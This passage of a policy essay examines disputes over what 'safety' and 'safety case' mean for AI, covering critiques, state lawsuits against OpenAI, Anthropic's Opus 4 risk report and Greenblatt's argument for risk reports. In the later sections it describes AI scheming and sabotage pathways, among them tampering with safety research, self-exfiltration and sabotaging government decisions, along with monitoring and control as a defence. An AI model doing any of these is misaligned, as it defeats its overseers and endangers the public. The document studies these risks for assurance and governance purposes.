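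One can accept these objections to the evidence for extinction without concluding that extinction lies outside the meaning of "safety". Khlaaf and Myers West's own account of risk can include it, because one of the two scales they take from Starr is societal risk, the chance of an event with many deaths. Nuclear engineers have worked with that scale for decades, and Buhl and colleagues use the same concept when they discuss an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Habli's definition doesn't put an upper limit on harm either, and he warns that the uncontrolled use of powerful models could have catastrophic consequences, although he also criticises an "unhealthy fixation on existential threats".

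Fearnley and Habli nevertheless class existential risk as a new kind of harm. This is persuasive for a future in which people survive but lose control over their lives, since no engineering standard treats that loss as an injury. It is much less persuasive for extinction, because safety engineering already treats death as a harm, and extinction would be the death of everyone.

Khlaaf is right to want falsifiable claims, and many claims about dangerous capabilities are falsifiable. If a developer says that its model cannot help an attacker break into a company's network, one break-in carried out with the model's help refutes the claim. Khlaaf and Myers West called concerns about such capabilities "speculative" in 2025, but the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* cites cybersecurity researchers who say that someone used Claude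 to steal Mexican government data. People who test for cyber capabilities are therefore looking for the causes of a harm that has already happened.

Extinction risk is harder to estimate because nobody can observe an extinction and then revise the estimate. Engineers face a milder form of this problem with meltdowns, and deal with it by splitting the path to disaster into steps they can check. A claim that AI could kill everyone should likewise be split into steps: what the system would have to be able to do, what would lead it to do so, and which safeguards would have to fail. Khlaaf's complaint is justified when people who warn of extinction skip these steps, but if they supply them, she would have to dispute the steps themselves.

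Some critics also object to the field's priorities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, whom Fearnley and Habli quote, regret that attention to existential risk may have overshadowed "decades of engineering and technical progress" on robust and reliable AI. Khlaaf similarly says that Anthropic, since its first safety policy, has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from present technology, such as everyday chatbot errors. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* takes a middle position, accepting existential risk as a legitimate subject but proposing methods from older industries, such as a confidential database of near misses like aviation's.

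Giving catastrophes priority doesn't in itself change what "safe" means, but it can lead a developer to use the word more narrowly. Suppose a company tests a model only for help with weapons and cyberattacks, then announces that the model is safe. A hospital might reasonably think this covers bad medical advice, which nobody tested for. The company could avoid misleading the hospital by saying that the model passed its tests for catastrophic misuse.

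### Who changed the meaning, and did they intend to?

Governments and civil society groups, as well as AI developers, have widened the meaning of "safety". Most of Fearnley and Habli's examples of systemic injustice come from governments and civil society. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, urged the government to adopt an "expansive" definition of AI safety. That year Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House Blueprint, argued in *Science* with the philosopher Seth Lazar that safe AI must also protect human rights, social justice and democracy. At the 2023 summit, Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, asked whether it was not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with explicit deepfakes. She was widening the concept to challenge the summit's focus.

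Developers bear more responsibility for the narrowing. They chose the thresholds in their frameworks, which are for capabilities that could cause severe harm. Academics, independent research groups and the drafters of SB 1047 also concentrated on catastrophes. But a company decides what its own framework covers, so it cannot blame the wider debate if it uses that framework to judge a model acceptable without considering ordinary injuries.

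Khlaaf and Myers West say that recent practice weakens safety principles "purposely or inadvertently", though they sometimes write as if the change were deliberate. Their title refers to "co-option", and they describe claims that "intend to signal compliance" with established standards. They show that developers had reasons to prefer a looser standard. AI companies sell to armed forces, and some of their leaders argue that the United States must stay ahead of China. But having these reasons is not evidence that developers acted on them. Companies also had an innocent reason to write about capabilities, because they could test these before they knew how customers would use a model.

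Khlaaf attributes a motive more plainly in her comments on Anthropic's decision to amend a core safety principle. She says the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" because keeping it is no longer in its interest, and calls the decision "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". This is her interpretation of why Anthropic weakened a commitment, which a company can do without changing what "safety" means.

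In an opinion article for *Nature* in September 2026, Khlaaf argued that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as aviation and banking companies do. That argument doesn't depend on proving that developers redefined "safety" deliberately, because an outside regulator would protect the public from honest confusion as well as deliberate evasion. Khlaaf and Myers West do not cite the kind of evidence needed to prove intent, such as an internal document in which a developer rejects the engineering definition because it would delay a release.

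## Does the choice of words matter in practice?

Two developers could publish the same 60 pages of analysis about similar models, one as a "safety case" and the other as a "risk report". The dispute over the term has little practical importance if buyers, lawmakers and judges treat both documents alike, but it matters if they ask fewer questions about the safety case, because its developer then gains trust from the title.

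### Buyers and lawmakers

A buyer who knows the defence standard has reason to think the term "safety case" implies a set of duties. Suppose a hospital wants to connect an AI model to the W1, the imaginary morphine pump, and the model's developer supplies a "safety case". The hospital's engineer may assume that someone has searched for hazards in medical use and that a named person has accepted the residual risk. But if the document is an inability argument about cyberattacks, nobody has looked at morphine doses. The engineer could find this out by reading the top-level claim, so the danger is greatest when a buyer checks only that a document with the required title has been supplied.

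Lawmakers can require a safety case without giving a regulator the power to reject it. British law already does something like this for high-rise homes, where people can live in a building before any regulator has considered its safety case report. A government that required "safety cases" for AI on similar terms could say it had borrowed a method from the nuclear and oil industries, but an inadequate case would not stop a release.

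Officials can also ask for proof of safety without calling it a safety case. After tests by OpenAI led to hacking, 15 states asked the company to stop those tests until it could show it was able to run them in a controlled and responsible way, according to the Iowa Attorney General. This was only a request, but it put the burden of proof on the company, as a safety case does.

### Borrowed reputation

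Critics say that papers such as *Safety Cases* and the one by Buhl and colleagues borrow the authority of older industries. Anthropic's decision not to use the term for its analysis of Claude Opus 4 is some evidence that the term carries this authority. The company called the analysis a "risk report" instead. In a talk about this work, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) says that in related fields "safety case" tends to imply rigorous methods and decades of experience with failure statistics. AI safety "is not there yet", he says, so Anthropic chose a "somewhat weaker term".

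This is a generous view of engineering practice, given the Nimrod safety case. But by then Anthropic had been working on misalignment safety cases for more than two years. If people with that much experience associate the term with such high standards, less specialised readers may well do the same.

The association can also put people off. Joshua Clymer, lead author of *Safety Cases*, has since advised people in the United States to avoid the term and say something like "risk assessments". He thinks Americans connect safety cases with hundreds of pages of paperwork, slow reviews and European regulation. He made the comment for an informal survey on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Another contributor had worked in oil and gas for a decade without hearing of safety cases, and the term cannot give a document much authority with readers like that.

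### "Safe" in court

Calling a product "safe" can have legal consequences. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under a state law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that ChatGPT was safe and had been adequately tested for safety. It cites OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and marketing that told parents the chatbot was safe for teenagers. It contrasts these claims with cases such as that of a Texas teenager who died in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly told him he could safely combine the supplement kratom with Xanax, an anti-anxiety drug.

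Under the Florida law, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI changed the meaning of "safe" on purpose, as some critics accuse developers of doing. Even the penalties for wilful violations, up to $10,000 each, require only that the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

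The court would still have to decide which statements are claims of fact. American courts generally don't treat vague boasts as deception, and a statement that safety is core to a company's mission is close to a vague boast. A claim of adequate testing is easier to check, because a court can examine which tests the company ran and what its policy required.

In September, a federal judge sent Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for a temporary injunction. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said "Stop calling it safe" in a video quoted by Stan (2026) in *Stop calling it safe*. The injunction would bar OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, and from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, so Florida is seeking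 more than a change of wording.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They too allege that the company misled people about whether ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Their suits involve a very broad meaning of "safety", with harms ranging from dangerous medical advice to, in Idaho's words, "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

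*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will keep adding safeguards, though "no system can be perfect". OpenAI also called for policies that apply to the whole AI industry, not just one company. In August, before the eight states sued, it introduced a version of ChatGPT with stronger protections for teenagers. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the suits may predate that version, but the states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous.

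Engineers would agree with OpenAI that no system is perfect, but they would also expect it to specify which risks remain and who has accepted them. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird raised the second point when she announced her suit. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that Bird quoted Altman as saying "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. "We refuse to accept that," Bird said. In the language of safety cases, Bird and Altman disagree about who may accept the residual risk.

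Florida's list of deceptive statements covers "safe" and "safety testing" and does not mention safety cases. But a published safety case would contain many specific statements about testing, and a state could check each one. A company that fears a suit over those statements has a reason to write its safety case carefully, and also a reason to keep it private or give it a less reassuring title.

### The case that the label matters little

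The Florida complaint also supports the view that a document's name makes little difference. OpenAI already had a frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, when it released GPT-4o in 2024. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI brought the launch forward to beat Google by a day and replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. If this is accurate, calling the evaluation a safety case would not have helped, because Altman would still have had the authority to overrule the safety staff.

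Anthropic's risk reports raise the same question of authority. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's safety policy, says that a risk report "isn't an automatic forcing function" but does feed into the decision to release a model. The report's effect therefore depends on who makes that decision and what else constrains them. By contrast, regulations forbid a North Sea platform to operate without an accepted safety case, and they would be just as strict if they called the document a risk report.

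### Labelled and unlabelled documents

If the label were informative, documents called safety cases would contain more argument, evidence and outside review than other documents. Few companies have published such documents, so only a handful can be compared.

Anthropic's report on Opus 4 is a useful one because the company deliberately avoided the term. In about 60 pages, it argues that deploying the model carries a very low risk of catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful acts by a misaligned model. Anthropic had expected to make three largely independent arguments, but according to Bowman each had a weakness:

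- **Capability:** without monitoring, current models can already do "a lot of quite scary things".
- **Alignment:** Bowman is fairly convinced that the models have no hidden malign intentions, but he doesn't think anyone can rule out rare failures in which something throws a model off its normal behaviour.
- **Control:** no frontier developer had all the monitoring and response systems that a compelling argument would need.

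Anthropic instead listed nine pathways to catastrophe. For example, the model might tamper with safety research, steal a copy of itself or sabotage government decisions. The team assembled a few dozen smaller claims, then wrote a couple of pages on each pathway explaining why the evidence indicated that the risk was low.

An engineer would organise the W1's safety case in much the same way, hazard by hazard. The work also uncovered a problem, as a good safety case should. A file permissions issue that nobody had been tracking was critical to two or three of the pathways. A separate team at Anthropic checked the facts and wrote a critique. METR, which had no financial relationship with Anthropic, reviewed an unredacted version and could request information from many parts of the company. Both reviewers disagreed with some details but agreed that the risk was very low.

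The report's main weakness is its timing. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and published the report that autumn, so, unlike an offshore safety case, the report could not have delayed the release.

In 2026 Anthropic published a longer, 104-page risk report organised by type of catastrophic risk. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that some risks are conspicuously missing from the report and suggests adding a section called "Risks Not Considered" to give reasons for each omission. An engineering label for the report might have helped, because the standard for assurance cases requires a justification for the choice of top-level claim.

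Google DeepMind researchers did use the term "safety case" in a 2025 paper on scheming, which is when a model covertly works against its developer. They tested whether models had the stealth and situational awareness that scheming would require. Their safety case is an inability argument, the kind that Bowman found increasingly doubtful for simple forms of sabotage. Someone who chose documents by title would pick this paper over the Opus 4 report, even though the report covers nine separate pathways and had an outside review.

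### Greenblatt's case for risk reports

Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who worries that writing safety cases will bias their authors, wants companies to concentrate on risk reports. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he proposes that each company publish all significant evidence about the current and near-term catastrophic risk from its work. The report would cover security breaches, misaligned behaviour, broken commitments, interviews with staff, and risks that the company lacks the evidence to rule out. It would not have to state how high the risk is. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would review the report and comment on its redactions.

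Greenblatt expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce mostly bad ones. He thinks that a company very likely wouldn't stop if it failed to write a good safety case, and that its staff would be under pressure to make the company look good.

He has also explained why a good case would be so hard to write for AI that outperforms the top human experts. His target is a total existential risk of less than 0.25 per cent over the company's lifetime. If companies build such AI within four years, he gives them less than a 20 per cent chance of making a convincing case that they meet it. They would need security strong enough to withstand the most capable governments' top-priority hacking operations, as well as evidence that the AI is not scheming. His estimates for scheming run as follows:

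1. If all the evidence about the model looks very favourable, which he considers perhaps 15 per cent likely, the probability of scheming might fall to about 3 per cent.
2. To get from 3 per cent to 0.25 per cent, the rest of the safety case must reduce the risk by a further factor of about 12.
3. Controls such as monitoring might reduce it by a factor of 10, but he sees perhaps a 40 per cent chance that even this would be infeasible at a price a competitive company could pay.

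A tenfold reduction would leave a risk of 0.3 per cent, still above his target. These numbers are one researcher's judgement, and the calculation treats uncontrolled scheming as if it always ended in catastrophe. But Greenblatt doesn't think relaxing the target would change much. He expects companies probably wouldn't pause even if they thought they were imposing a 5 per cent existential risk every year, because they would fall behind their rivals. He also thinks a relatively responsible company often shouldn't pause, since it could use its AI to reduce the risk from less careful developers.

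Greenblatt himself sets out a good reply, which is that developers should bear the burden of proof. When evidence is scarce, a company writing a safety case may have to admit that it cannot show its model is safe, which sounds like a reason to pause. A company writing a risk report can instead say that it found no compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like a reason to continue. Suppose nobody has tested the W1's low-battery alarm with old batteries. This leaves a claim in a safety case without support, but in a risk report it may be one line in a list of unknowns. The label can therefore influence what people conclude from missing evidence.

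He agrees that the burden of proof belongs with developers, but doubts that a poor safety case would provoke strong action. He wants companies to say when they can no longer make a compelling argument for safety. He would also let them include a safety case in the risk report for outsiders to criticise. This would keep much of the burden of proof on developers, if readers notice when the safety case is missing or weak.

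Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case should involve gathering evidence about risk throughout development. They see Greenblatt's complaint as a sign that AI developers have been writing the wrong kind of safety case. This answers his point about evidence but not his point about incentives. A company that uses the best engineering methods still has reasons to make its product look safer than it is, and can do so more easily if nobody has the power to reject the case.

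One reader of Greenblatt's post noted that companies would probably tie safety cases to new releases, whereas a risk report can also cover models that a company uses only internally. Another objected to the conditions under which Greenblatt would require full reports, such as AI making algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster. There is no agreed way to measure this speedup, so companies could delay the reports for a long time. A third said that the choice looks very different if someone evaluates the safety case and can stop research when safety is in doubt. This qualification matters because Greenblatt's forecast is mainly about companies that decide for themselves. He acknowledges that someone more optimistic about regulation might reach a different conclusion.

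### What the surveyed experts said

The EA Forum survey was about whether safety cases deserve a high priority. The person who ran it emailed researchers working on AI safety cases and reviewed published work. Only two of the experts it quotes, Clymer and one anonymous expert, shared their views by email. The other answers are quotations from papers and posts, including those by Greenblatt and by Buhl and colleagues. The finding that "experts disagree" therefore comes mostly from a literature review and cannot show how common each view is.

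The anonymous expert thought that safety cases would make frontier AI safer and should probably be a major focus of AI governance. The expert argued that developers want to release models that may be unsafe, so they should have to explain why a release is safe enough. Clymer thought that developers could already write comprehensive safety cases, but that publishing them was not worth the work. He expected most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking among researchers. For public policy, he preferred risk reports in the near term, because safety cases take more work and would restrict AI development more.

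Clymer also thought that developers could give high assurance against the misuse of current models to make biological or chemical weapons, but that for at least five years they could not do the same for extinction from vastly superhuman AI. A policy on what to call these documents might need to treat the two risks separately, since one company could have a good safety case for the first and at most a risk report for the second.

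### Comparing the remedies

People who think the term misleads readers have several ways to respond.

| Remedy | Mistake it could prevent | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve "safety case" for work that meets the engineering definition | Crediting a thin document with the record of nuclear power | Nobody controls how other people use the term |
| Qualify it, as in "safety case sketch" | Treating a research exercise as a finished case | Readers may drop the qualifier |
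| Say "assurance case" | Taking a narrow claim for a claim of overall safety | The standard does not require a search for hazards |
| Say "risk report" | Assuming that the system is safe | The developer may no longer have to argue for safety |
| Keep "safety case" and add the missing duties | Expecting duties that the developer has not taken on | Someone needs the power to enforce them |

Anthropic in effect tried to reserve the term when it called the Opus 4 document a risk report, but it only partly succeeded. Bowman's talk has "Safety Case" in its title, and the summary that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published with it describes the report as "the first safety case from a frontier lab" to address this kind of misalignment.

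A qualifier works best when readers can tell from it what is missing. "Sketch" signals that the argument is unfinished. "Alignment safety case" is less helpful, because a buyer could take it to mean a complete case that a model is aligned.

"Assurance case" is often the most accurate name for a structured argument about one property, such as a model's inability to carry out a particular attack. But the term is unfamiliar to most people, and some may hear "assurance" as a promise.

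After the Nimrod disaster, Haddon-Cave proposed a new name for safety cases, similar to "risk report", but the Ministry of Defence never tried it. The Opus 4 report is a small trial of the idea. Anthropic still used the report to argue for a reassuring conclusion, so the new name did not make it neutral. The critiques by METR and Anthropic's own reviewers probably did more to counter bias than the title.

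Adding the missing duties is the only remedy in the table that changes what a developer has to do, and it is the closest to what Feakins and colleagues want. Without waiting for a law, a company could finish the document before release, name the person who accepts the residual risk, and give an outside reviewer the power to delay the launch.
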